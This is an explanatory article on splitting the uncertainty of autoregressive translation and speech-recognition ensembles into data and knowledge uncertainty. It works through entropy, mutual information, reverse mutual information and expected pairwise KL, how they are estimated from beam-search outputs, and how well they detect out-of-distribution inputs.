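# Total, data and knowledge uncertainty in autoregressive sequence models, and their use in detecting distribution shift

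## What are total, data and knowledge uncertainty?

Total, data and knowledge uncertainty are three measures of how unsure a machine-learning model is about an output. Data uncertainty comes from the task itself, so more training can't remove it. For example, an English sentence can have several good German translations. Knowledge uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data of the right kind would reduce it. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two. Researchers usually estimate all three by comparing the predictions of several models for the same task. One of their main uses is detecting distribution shift, where a system receives inputs unlike the ones it learned from.

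Separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty is useful because they call for different responses. Malinin (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment*, gives the case of choosing new examples to add to a training set. Collecting examples with high data uncertainty is pointless because the uncertainty will remain afterwards, so it is more useful to collect examples with high knowledge uncertainty. Similarly, a translation system already in use needs no intervention when it divides its probability between two good wordings, but it probably does when it is uncertain because the text is in a language missing from its training data.

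### Models that write one token at a time

Take the English question "Are you coming?" In German it is "Kommst du?" to a friend and "Kommen Sie?" to a stranger. (German also has a plural form, which the example ignores.)

A translation model does not choose between those two sentences as wholes. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it takes them from a fixed list, the vocabulary, that often runs to tens of thousands of entries. For the first position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary: perhaps 0.5 to "Kommst", 0.5 to "Kommen" and almost nothing to the rest. Once one of them is in place, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the second position, based on both the English question and the German so far. After "Kommst" nearly all the probability goes to "du", and after "Kommen" nearly all of it goes to "Sie".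 A model that works like this is autoregressive. The probability of a whole translation y for an input x is then a product over the positions:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The same scheme covers machine translation and end-to-end speech recognition, as Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, point out.

All the uncertainty in the example is at the first position. At the second, the preceding German determines the token. Malinin and Gales observe that this is typical, since uncertainty about early tokens depends more on the input and uncertainty about late tokens depends more on the tokens before them. A single token's uncertainty is therefore always specific to its context, and getting one number for a whole sentence requires additional methods.

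### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on over the tokens of the vocabulary,

H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and is highest, at ln K, when all K tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The even split between "Kommst" and "Kommen" has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the input included an earlier sentence showing that the speaker was talking to a friend, the split might be 99 to 1, and the entropy would drop to 0.06 nats.

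Malinin shows how entropy increases with the difficulty of a task, using an artificial dataset of three classes, each a cluster of points. When the clusters are well separated, the average entropy of the true class, given the point, is 0.002 nats. When they overlap, it is 0.706 nats, where the maximum is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Both values are calculated without a model, so the difference comes entirely from the data.

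The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two sets of probabilities over the same tokens:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose one translation model assigns "Kommst" and "Kommen" probabilities of 99% and 1%, and another assigns them 50% each. The divergence from the 99/1 model to the 50/50 model is 0.64 nats. In the opposite direction it is 1.61 nats, because any token that is likely under p and very unlikely under q adds a lot to the divergence.

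### Splitting the uncertainty with an ensemble

The entropy of one model's prediction does not show where the uncertainty comes from. A 50/50 split between "Kommst" and "Kommen" might reflect a real ambiguity in the English, or the model might have seen too few German questions to predict the word reliably. We can distinguish these causes by comparing the predictions of several models.

An ensemble is a set of models for the same task, usually copies of one network that differ only in random seed, which determines things like their starting weights. Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models this way for each language pair. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it uses a single network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each prediction, so each run acts as a different member. With either method, ten members need about ten times as much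 computation as one to make a prediction, which is a serious drawback for a large model.

The theory behind this is Bayesian. Many different settings of a network's parameters fit the training data reasonably well, and Bayes' rule gives a probability distribution over these settings, called the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for any but very small neural networks, so the members of the ensemble are treated as samples from it. This is why the average of their predictions is called the "predictive posterior". If the two members of an ensemble give "Kommst" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the predictive posterior gives it 0.5.

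Write pₘ for the prediction of member m, M for the number of members and p̄ for the predictive posterior. For a single token the three quantities are

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

data uncertainty = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

knowledge uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' average prediction, and data uncertainty is the average entropy of their individual predictions. Only total uncertainty includes disagreement between members. The difference between the two is the mutual information (MI) between the token and the model parameters, which is how much the prediction's entropy would fall on average if we learned which member was right.

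A short calculation shows why the difference can never be negative. Take the KL divergence from each member to the predictive posterior. Since ln(pₘ / p̄) equals ln pₘ − ln p̄, that divergence breaks into −H(pₘ) and −Σ pₘ ln p̄. Now average over the members. The pₘ average to p̄, so −Σ pₘ ln p̄ becomes −Σ p̄ ln p̄, which is the entropy of the predictive posterior. Therefore

(1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

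Knowledge uncertainty is the average divergence of the ensemble members' predictions from their mean prediction. It is zero only when every member makes the same prediction. With M equally weighted members, it cannot exceed ln M, which is about 0.69 nats for two members and 2.30 nats for ten.

The example below uses two models and two tokens to show how total uncertainty splits into data and knowledge uncertainty. Each pair of percentages gives the probability of "Kommst", then of "Kommen".

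| Model A | Model B | Average | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99 / 1 | 1 / 99 | 50 / 50 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 70 / 30 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

(The values are in nats, and rounding accounts for the odd hundredth.)

The pair of 50/50 models and the pair that contradict each other have the same average prediction, 50/50, and the same total uncertainty, 0.69, so the average alone can't distinguish them. The two 50/50 models both predict that either form of address fits the English equally well, so all of their uncertainty is data uncertainty. The contradictory models each put nearly all of the probability on a different form, so almost all of their uncertainty is knowledge uncertainty. Real cases tend to have some of each, like the pair with one 90/10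 model and one 50/50 model.

When two models both give 99/1, total and data uncertainty are close to zero and knowledge uncertainty is zero, even if both models are making the same mistake. This is one of several reasons why people dispute whether mutual information should be called knowledge uncertainty.

### Where the split comes from

The formula began as a way of choosing training data. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) worked on active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples that people should label next. They wanted the example whose label would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior over parameters. This is difficult to compute directly because the posterior usually has many dimensions, and the algorithm would need to update it for every possible label of every candidate example.

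They avoided this by rewriting the expected reduction, which is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the parameters. It can therefore be calculated from entropies of the label, as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For a yes-or-no label, these are entropies of coin flips. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because it looks for inputs on which the average prediction is uncertain but the individual parameter settings each give confident predictions. *BatchBALD* (2019), which extends the method to choosing examples in batches, describes the same quantity as a measure of how strongly predictions and parameters are coupled.

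Maximum entropy sampling, an older criterion, omits the subtraction and uses only the entropy of the average prediction. Houlsby and colleagues explain that in classification it can therefore keep selecting points to label near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions, where the answer is ambiguous anyway.

The two parts are also called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, names that come from a separate tradition. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in the model that enough data would remove. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses the formula's average entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and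 its mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Depeweg and colleagues also tested whether the split is useful. In one experiment, a small network learned a noisy sine curve whose noise varied along its length. Its 750 training points were clustered in three places, with few in between. Mutual information was high in the gaps between clusters, but total entropy did not distinguish the gaps from other regions. The researchers then used each measure to choose new training data for 150 rounds and scored the resulting networks by the log-likelihood of held-out data, where higher is better. Mutual information reached −1.79 and total entropy −1.92. In a second task, the network had to predict the moves of a simulated agent that is sent back to the start whenever it crosses one edge of its world. The difference was larger there, with mutual information scoring 1.18 and total entropy 0.57.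 In a third task, where the data followed two curves at once, the scores were nearly equal (−2.04 and −2.06) because the two measures rose and fell together.

These were toy problems, and the networks had only two layers of twenty units. Still, the near-tie illustrates that subtracting data uncertainty helps only when it varies between inputs in a way that hides knowledge uncertainty. Otherwise, total uncertainty ranks the inputs just as well. For the simulated agent, mutual information peaked near the edge that sent the agent back, although training data were scarcest in another corner. The jump made the region near that edge harder to learn, so the network needed more data there. Knowledge uncertainty therefore depends on how hard a region is to learn as well as on how many training examples are nearby.

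Malinin's thesis uses the terms "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty" and applies the formula to ensembles of neural classifiers. A footnote defines knowledge uncertainty more narrowly than epistemic uncertainty is usually defined. It covers only uncertainty from a mismatch between the input and the training distribution, not uncertainty about familiar kinds of input that are rare in the training set. The formula cannot separate these two kinds of uncertainty, and Malinin and Gales give "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as other names for data and knowledge uncertainty.

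The distinction between data and knowledge uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as aleatoric (data) or epistemic (knowledge) depending on the type of model and the information it receives. For example, when a system translates "Are you coming?" into German with no other context, the choice between "du" and "Sie" is data uncertainty. If the system also receives the previous page of dialogue, uncertainty about the same choice becomes knowledge uncertainty, which better training could remove. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, also report evidence that treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts breaks down when the ensemble is small or its members are poor samples from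 the posterior.

### From disagreement to a detector

Suppose a translation system trained on English news receives transcribed speech, English with the words in random order, or French. Each is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Malinin formally defines an input as out-of-distribution if its probability density under the training distribution falls below some threshold. In practice that density is unknown, so detection requires a substitute, and disagreement within an ensemble is a natural candidate.

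Training pushes every ensemble member towards the same answers on the training data and on inputs close to it. Far from that data, training doesn't constrain the answers, so a network's output depends on accidents such as its starting weights, which differ between members. The members should therefore disagree on unfamiliar inputs but agree on familiar ones, including ambiguous ones, since each member has learned the ambiguity. Total uncertainty rises for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, while knowledge uncertainty should rise only for unfamiliar ones, which is the argument for preferring it as a detector of distribution shift.

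Mutual information is not guaranteed to be high away from the training data. Malinin trained ten small networks on the three well-separated clusters and mapped their uncertainty over the surrounding space. As expected, mutual information was low among the training points and high in parts of the space outside them. But far from the training data and away from the boundaries between classes, every measure of uncertainty was low again. This was probably because all ten networks had extended their class regions outwards in much the same way, so they agreed confidently about places where none of them had training examples. Since this happens with three clusters, it can also happen with language.

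Some shifts are also undetectable by any method that uses only the inputs. If a client decides that all translations must now use the formal "Sie", the English sentences stay the same and only the right answers change. Malinin concludes that such a detector can work only where the inputs change, whether or not the answers change too. A change in the inputs alone is called covariate shift.

To detect distribution shift, a system computes a score for each input, such as its knowledge uncertainty, and flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the system catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms. To compare two scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating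 characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the ROC-AUC.

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution sentences score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and two OOD sentences score 0.4 and 1.1. The OOD sentence at 1.1 scores higher than all three in-distribution sentences, and the one at 0.4 scores higher only than the one at 0.2. The OOD sentence therefore scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of about 67%.

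A perfect detector gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%. A value below 50% means that uncertainty tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ordinary ones. This is worse than guessing, because the detector would flag ordinary text and miss OOD text. Negating the score would turn 30% into 70% for the shift that caused the reversed ranking, but it would ruin the detector for every shift on which the original score worked. The operator rarely knows in advance which kind of shift will occur.

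ROC-AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the operator gets about fifty false alarms for every OOD input. ROC-AUC also depends on which two test sets are compared. A score that separates news from shuffled words may do much worse at separating news from speech.

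In Malinin and Gales's translation experiments, knowledge uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs better than total uncertainty, often far better. On text in the wrong language, total uncertainty's detection score falls below 50%. In image classification on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, total uncertainty is the better detector on three of four test sets.

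## How is the split computed for a whole sequence?

The definitions for a single token carry over to a whole sequence. Each ensemble member gives a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and the predictive posterior gives each translation the average of those probabilities. With P(y) as shorthand for P(y | x),

P̄(y) = (1/M) Σ Pₘ(y)

Total uncertainty, data uncertainty and mutual information (MI) are then defined as before, except that the sums run over whole translations instead of single tokens, and there are far too many translations to list. Malinin and Gales therefore found ways to estimate these quantities from the outputs an ensemble already produces. MI was difficult to estimate this way, so they introduced a related measure that is easier to estimate.

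### Three measures of disagreement

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so there are several ways to measure how far the members of an ensemble disagree:

MI = (1/M) Σₘ KL(Pₘ ‖ P̄)

RMI = (1/M) Σₘ KL(P̄ ‖ Pₘ)

EPKL = (1/M²) Σₘ Σₙ KL(Pₘ ‖ Pₙ)

MI is the average divergence from each member to the predictive posterior. Reverse mutual information (RMI), which Malinin and Gales introduced, is the average divergence from the predictive posterior to each member. The expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) is the average divergence between members over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, which contributes zero.

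The table below gives all three for pairs of models choosing between "Kommst" and "Kommen", in nats.

| Model A | Model B | MI | RMI | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 99 / 1 | 1 / 99 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 2.25 |
| 99.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 99.99 | 0.69 | 3.91 | 4.60 |

MI and RMI are close when the models disagree mildly, but they differ more when each model assigns high probability to a different outcome. With two models, MI cannot exceed 0.69 nats. RMI and EPKL have no upper limit, because they keep growing as one model's probability approaches zero for an outcome that the rest of the ensemble gives high probability.

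In every row, EPKL is the sum of MI and RMI. To see why, expand the divergence between two members into −H(Pₘ) − Σ Pₘ ln Pₙ and average over all pairs. The Pₘ average to P̄, which leaves

EPKL = C − data uncertainty, where C = −(1/M) Σₙ Σ P̄ ln Pₙ

C is the average cross-entropy between the predictive posterior and the members. It is high when the members give low probability to the outputs that the ensemble as a whole produces. Expanding RMI in the same way gives

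RMI = C − total uncertainty

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels C, so EPKL − RMI equals total uncertainty minus data uncertainty. That difference is MI, so RMI = EPKL − MI.

These equations also show why only MI can be added to data uncertainty to give total uncertainty. For the pair that contradict each other at 99/1, total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, data uncertainty is 0.06 and C is 2.31. If EPKL were the knowledge uncertainty, total uncertainty would be EPKL plus data uncertainty, which equals C, but no distribution over two tokens has an entropy above 0.69. If RMI were the knowledge uncertainty, data uncertainty would be 0.69 − 1.61, but it can't be negative. RMI and EPKL can still rank inputs by how much the members disagree, which is enough for detection.

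RMI computes what information theorists call lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), which Palomar and Verdú defined by swapping the two arguments of the divergence in mutual information. Girardi, Oufkir and colleagues (2025) note in *Umlaut information* that mutual information is a linear combination of entropies, but lautum information is not. The clean split of total uncertainty into data and knowledge uncertainty depends on mutual information being such a combination.

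### Why exact values are out of reach

An exact calculation would need the probability of every possible output from each of Malinin and Gales's ten translation models. With a vocabulary of K tokens, there are K to the power L possible outputs of length L. Their models had a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁶ possible outputs of ten tokens. The German sentences in their main test set averaged 28 words. Even if every word were a single token, there would be about 10¹²⁹ possible outputs of that length.

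Outputs also vary in length, so the set of possible sequences is infinite. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that efficient exact methods exist only for some very simple kinds of language model and should not be expected for neural networks. But almost all possible outputs are gibberish with negligible probability, so a small sample of likely outputs can give a usable estimate.

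### Estimating entropy from a few outputs

The entropy of the predictive posterior is the average of −ln P̄(y) over outputs drawn from it. The simplest estimate draws S outputs and takes their mean:

joint-sequence estimate = −(1/S) Σₛ ln P̄(yₛ)

It uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the ensemble actually generated. At each position, though, the models also compute a probability for every other token in the vocabulary, and a second estimate makes use of them. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

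−ln P̄(y) = −ln P̄(y₁) − ln P̄(y₂ | y₁) − ln P̄(y₃ | y₁, y₂) − …

Averaged over many draws, the term for the first token equals the entropy of the first token's distribution. The term for the second token, averaged over draws that share the same first token, equals the entropy of the second token's distribution in that context. The same holds at every later position. Each term can therefore give way to the entropy that it estimates, which the models' output already determines:

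chain-rule estimate = (1/S) Σₛ Σₗ H(P̄(· | tokens of yₛ before position l))

Suppose the predictive posterior allows only two outputs, "Kommst du" with probability 0.9 and "Kommen Sie" with probability 0.1, so the first word determines the second. The true entropy is 0.33 nats. A joint-sequence estimate from one draw is 0.11 if the draw is "Kommst du" and 2.30 if it is "Kommen Sie". The estimate averages 0.33 over many draws, but no single draw gives a value close to that. The chain-rule estimate adds the entropy at the first position, 0.33, to the entropy at the second, zero, so it is correct for either draw.

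Real sentences are uncertain at many positions, so a single draw rarely gives the exact answer, but the chain-rule estimate is still the steadier of the two. Amini and colleagues proved a matching result for the KL divergence between language models, showing that replacing the sampled terms with exact token-level divergences leaves the long-run average unchanged and never increases the variance. When they estimated the divergence of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from a version fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, the token-level method reduced the variance substantially.

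The joint-sequence estimate is noisier, but it can be useful when the task is to judge one specific translation rather than the input as a whole. Malinin and Gales note that it is more sensitive to the particular outputs under consideration, because it ignores tokens that the ensemble did not generate.

### Estimating knowledge uncertainty

The KL divergence has a chain rule too. The divergence between two distributions over sequences, P and Q, is the sum of their token-level divergences, averaged over contexts drawn from P:

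KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₗ E[KL(P(· | context) ‖ Q(· | context))], with contexts drawn from P

A context here means the tokens before position l, and the contexts have to come from P, the distribution on the left. In MI, that distribution is an individual member, so estimating MI correctly requires drawing outputs from each member separately and scoring them under the whole ensemble. This is extra work because ordinary decoding produces outputs from the average of the members.

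Malinin and Gales's alternative needs less computation. It adds up the MI of each token in outputs that the ensemble has already produced. Because the contexts in these outputs come from the ensemble's average rather than from each member, the result stays biased no matter how many outputs are used.

An artificial case shows the size of the bias. Suppose every output has two positions, each filled by X or Y. At both positions, model A gives X a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1, whatever came before. At the first position, the MI is 0.37 nats. At the second, the first token is evidence about which model generated the sequence. If that token is X, model A generated it nine times out of ten, and drawing contexts from each model separately would pair that X with model A nine times as often as with model B. With those weights, the second token adds only 0.15 nats, so the exact MI for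 the whole sequence is 0.51 nats.

The low-compute estimate weights the models equally at every position, so it adds 0.37 nats twice and gives 0.74 nats, which is above the two-model limit of 0.69. More samples cannot correct this error, because every possible output gives the same 0.74.

The same limit applies to real ensembles. With ten models, the exact MI of a sequence is at most 2.30 nats, however long the sequence is, or 0.08 nats per token for a 28-token output. The low-compute estimate can reach 2.30 nats at every token, so it is better understood as the members' average disagreement per token than as an approximation to the MI of the sequence. That disagreement may still be a good signal of unfamiliar input, and Malinin and Gales keep the estimate for this reason. The low-compute chain-rule estimate of EPKL has the same bias, because its KL divergences also have individual members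 on the left.

RMI avoids the problem. The distribution on the left is the predictive posterior, so outputs drawn from the ensemble supply exactly the right contexts. Both kinds of estimate then approach the true value as the number of samples grows. The chain-rule estimate adds up token-level RMI along each output. The joint-sequence estimate compares the ensemble's probability for each output with the members' probabilities:

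joint-sequence RMI = (1/S) Σₛ [ln P̄(yₛ) − (1/M) Σₘ ln Pₘ(yₛ)]

Amini and colleagues warn that a simple sampling estimate of a KL divergence can be negative, although the true value never is. This can't happen with joint-sequence RMI, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, which makes the expression in brackets non-negative for every output. A joint-sequence estimate of MI can be negative, because a member can easily generate an output to which the rest of the ensemble gives a higher probability.

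### From beam search to a single score

Drawing outputs at random would take too many samples, and the system would still need a rule for choosing which translation to return. Translation systems typically use beam search instead, which builds outputs one token at a time. At each step, it extends every partial output with every possible next token and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable results (the beam). Malinin and Gales used a beam of 5 for translation and 20 for speech recognition.

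Their procedure for scoring an input has four steps:

1. Run beam search with the whole ensemble, and keep all the finished outputs in the beam as well as the best one.
2. At each position of each output, compute the chosen measure from the members' predictions. A chain-rule estimate uses their probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while a joint-sequence estimate uses only their probabilities for the generated token.
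3. Add up the values along each output and divide by its length.
4. Take a weighted average over the outputs in the beam.

The models have already computed every probability these steps need, so the score adds almost no computation to translating with an ensemble.

The weights in the fourth step are necessary because a beam is not a random sample. Random draws would produce a likely output many times and an unlikely one rarely, but beam search returns each output once. Malinin and Gales treat beam search as a form of importance sampling, in which weights correct for the way the outputs were chosen. The weight of output b is

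πᵦ = P̄(yᵦ)^(1/T) / Σₖ P̄(yₖ)^(1/T)

where k runs over the outputs in the beam and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, the weights are proportional to the outputs' probabilities. Higher temperatures make them more equal. If a beam holds two outputs and one is three times as probable as the other, the weights are 75% and 25% at T = 1, and 53% and 47% at T = 10.

This correction is only partial because the weights sum to one within the beam, which ignores all other outputs, and beam search favors high-probability outputs. RMI is guaranteed to reach the true value with unlimited random samples, but not with the five best outputs. With a beam of one, the joint-sequence estimate of total uncertainty is the negative log-probability of the best translation divided by its length.

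Raising the temperature T always improved the detection of OOD inputs in translation, especially with joint-sequence RMI, but made it worse in speech recognition. Malinin and Gales therefore set T to 10 for translation and 1 for speech. They suggest the difference arises because a sentence can have several equally good translations, each of which carries useful information, while a recording has only one correct transcription. But they say the cause is not entirely clear. Temperature is also hard to choose in practice, because an operator needs examples of OOD inputs to find out which setting works.

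The number of outputs matters less. On English sentences with shuffled tokens, using all five outputs instead of only the best raised the ROC-AUC of the chain-rule estimate of MI from 96.4% to 96.7%. On transcripts of spoken English, it raised the ROC-AUC of joint-sequence RMI from 73.3% to 75.0%. The gains for joint-sequence RMI were larger when the input was in the wrong language.

### The effect of length

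Dividing by length has a much larger effect. Entropy adds up along a sequence, so a long, fairly predictable sentence can have a higher summed entropy than a short, unpredictable one, and a detector that used the undivided sum would partly measure length.

Malinin and Gales tested this with their English–German ensemble, using news as the in-distribution data. The figures are ROC-AUC percentages for detecting two kinds of OOD input.

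| Measure | Shuffled English, not normalised | Shuffled English, normalised | Spoken English, not normalised | Spoken English, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, chain-rule | 65.6 | 82.9 | 52.1 | 66.0 |
| MI, chain-rule | 86.8 | 96.7 | 60.4 | 73.2 |
| RMI, joint-sequence | 92.1 | 96.5 | 66.4 | 75.0 |

Shuffling a sentence doesn't change its length in tokens, so the ordinary and shuffled inputs have the same range of lengths. But length still affects detection, because a long ordinary sentence can accumulate more uncertainty than a short shuffled one. When detecting shuffled sentences, length normalisation helps total uncertainty most, probably because even familiar text adds data uncertainty at every token but little knowledge uncertainty, since the ensemble members mostly agree about it.

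A difference in length between the two test sets makes the problem worse. In speech recognition, the in-distribution recordings were of books read aloud and averaged 20 words, while one OOD set came from meetings and averaged 7. Normalisation raised the ROC-AUC of chain-rule entropy on the meetings from 85.2% to 96.5%. The short recordings probably had less total uncertainty, although each word was harder to recognise. Normalisation improved detection in nearly all of Malinin and Gales's comparisons. The main exception was French input to the English–German system.

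Length normalisation has a small theoretical drawback. When output lengths vary, each sum is divided by a length that depends on tokens generated later, so the joint-sequence and chain-rule estimates of entropy can converge to slightly different values. They converge to the same value if the sums are not normalised or if all outputs have the same length.

### Two ways to average the models

The predictive posterior for a whole sequence can be defined in two ways. The first averages the probabilities that the members assign to the entire output, as in the definition of P̄ above. The second averages the members' predictions at each position and multiplies those averages together. Malinin and Gales call the first an "expectation of products" and the second a "product of expectations".

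The two models from the earlier example, which give X a probability of 0.9 and 0.1 at each position, show that the results differ. For the output XX,

whole sequences: (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41

token by token: (0.9 + 0.1)/2 × (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25

Whole-sequence averaging assumes that a single unknown model in the ensemble generated the entire output, so earlier tokens are evidence about which model it was. For example, take two equally weighted models, where A gives token X a probability of 0.9 at every position and B gives it 0.1. If the first token is X, A is nine times as likely as B to have generated the output, and the probability of a second X rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Token-by-token averaging treats each token as if it came from a model picked at random, so the probability stays at 0.5.

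Only whole-sequence averaging fits the Bayesian definitions exactly. Under token-by-token averaging, total uncertainty minus data uncertainty is not the mutual information between the sequence and the model parameters. In the XY example, this difference is 0.74 nats, the same as the low-compute estimate, instead of 0.51. RMI estimates still converge, but to the divergence from the token-by-token average.

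Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* that averaging token by token requires all the models to run in step, and the models are hard to fit on one graphics processor and slow to coordinate across several. It also requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial language models do not provide. Their whole-sequence methods need only finished outputs, which each model can generate separately. To sample from a whole-sequence average, the system can simply pick a model at random and have it generate the entire output.

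Other ways of combining models are much harder to apply to whole sequences. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied several, including multiplying the models' probabilities so that only outputs likely under all of them score highly. They looked for GPT-2 completions that suit both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying token by token put too much probability on "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan.", because bland words fit both prompts at each step. As a check, they scored the same completions under a single prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. The probabilities under that prompt had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-sequence scores and 0.09 with the token-by-token scores.

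That example uses products, so the size of its mismatch does not apply to averages. In Malinin and Gales's experiments with averages, the token-by-token method worked slightly better, although it is theoretically less consistent. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. On English–German, a single model scored 28.8, whole-sequence averaging 29.9 and token-by-token averaging 30.1. The 0.2 difference between the averaging methods is no larger than the variation they report between single models. The difference was clearer in speech recognition. On the noisier of two test sets of recorded books, the word error rate was 14.7% for a single model, 12.6% with whole-sequence averaging and 11.3% with token-by-token averaging. Malinin and Gales speculate that token-by-token averaging helps beam search because beam search also makes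 its decisions one token at a time.

The choice has a far greater effect on one of the uncertainty measures. The system can compute every measure under both kinds of average for the same outputs, whichever kind produced them. These are the ROC-AUC percentages for detecting shuffled English with the English–German ensemble:

| Measure | Token by token | Whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| MI, chain-rule | 96.7 | 72.1 |
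| EPKL, chain-rule | 96.9 | 95.0 |
| RMI, chain-rule | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| RMI, joint-sequence | 96.5 | 95.2 |

With outputs from token-by-token decoding, MI lost almost 25 points under whole-sequence averaging, while RMI hardly changed. When whole-sequence averaging also produced the outputs, MI computed from whole-sequence averages fell to 47.6%, slightly worse than guessing, while MI computed token by token still reached 96.7%. The low score therefore comes from how MI is computed rather than from the translations.

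Malinin and Gales don't establish the reason, but the XY example suggests one. Suppose the output is XXX. Under whole-sequence averaging, model A's weight is 50% at the first position, 90% at the second and 99% at the third, so the predictive posterior becomes almost identical to model A's own prediction. The predictive posterior's entropy minus the members' average entropy falls from 0.37 to 0.15 and then to 0.02 nats, although the two models disagree as strongly at the third position as at the first. If the dominant model is also more confident than the others, the difference can be negative. A detector that relies on this difference would therefore miss disagreement at later positions.

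RMI behaves differently because it compares the predictive posterior with each member separately and gives every member equal weight. In the example, the posterior moves away from model B as it moves towards model A, which raises token-level RMI from 0.51 to 0.86 nats. This would explain why RMI detects shuffled sentences about equally well under both kinds of average. Malinin and Gales used token-by-token averaging to produce the translations and transcriptions for their main detection experiments because it gave slightly better outputs.

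## Does knowledge uncertainty flag unfamiliar inputs in translation?

Knowledge uncertainty flags most kinds of unfamiliar input in translation, usually better than total uncertainty does. Its advantage is small for transcribed speech and very large for text in the wrong language, where total uncertainty tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. But knowledge uncertainty also nearly fails when an English–French ensemble receives German.

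### The experiment

Malinin and Gales trained one ensemble to translate English into German and another to translate English into French. Each ensemble had ten models built on Transformer-big, a large version of the network design behind most modern language systems. The training data came from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The English–German set (WMT 2017) has 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the English–French set (WMT 2014) has 40.8 million. Both mix policy documents, news and web text.

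The familiar inputs were the 3,003 English sentences of newstest2014, a standard test set of news text. There were four kinds of OOD input:

- **Speech transcripts:** 2,620 transcribed recordings from LibriSpeech, a speech recognition dataset.
- **Shuffled English:** the news sentences with their tokens in random order.
- **French:** the French version of the news test set.
- **German:** the German version.

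The speakers in LibriSpeech are reading books aloud, so the shift is at least partly from news to storybooks, though Malinin and Gales describe the transcripts as spoken English, which is structured differently from written English.

These are the ROC-AUC percentages for the English–German ensemble, using all five outputs in the beam:

| OOD input | Entropy, chain-rule | Entropy, joint-sequence | MI, chain-rule | RMI, chain-rule | RMI, joint-sequence |
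|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcripts | 66.0 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Shuffled English | 82.9 | 82.7 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| French | 27.1 | 21.7 | 65.2 | 74.8 | 79.6 |
| German | 40.8 | 34.9 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 89.2 |

On shuffled English, chain-rule entropy, which measures total uncertainty, puts 17% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3% or 4% for every measure of knowledge uncertainty.

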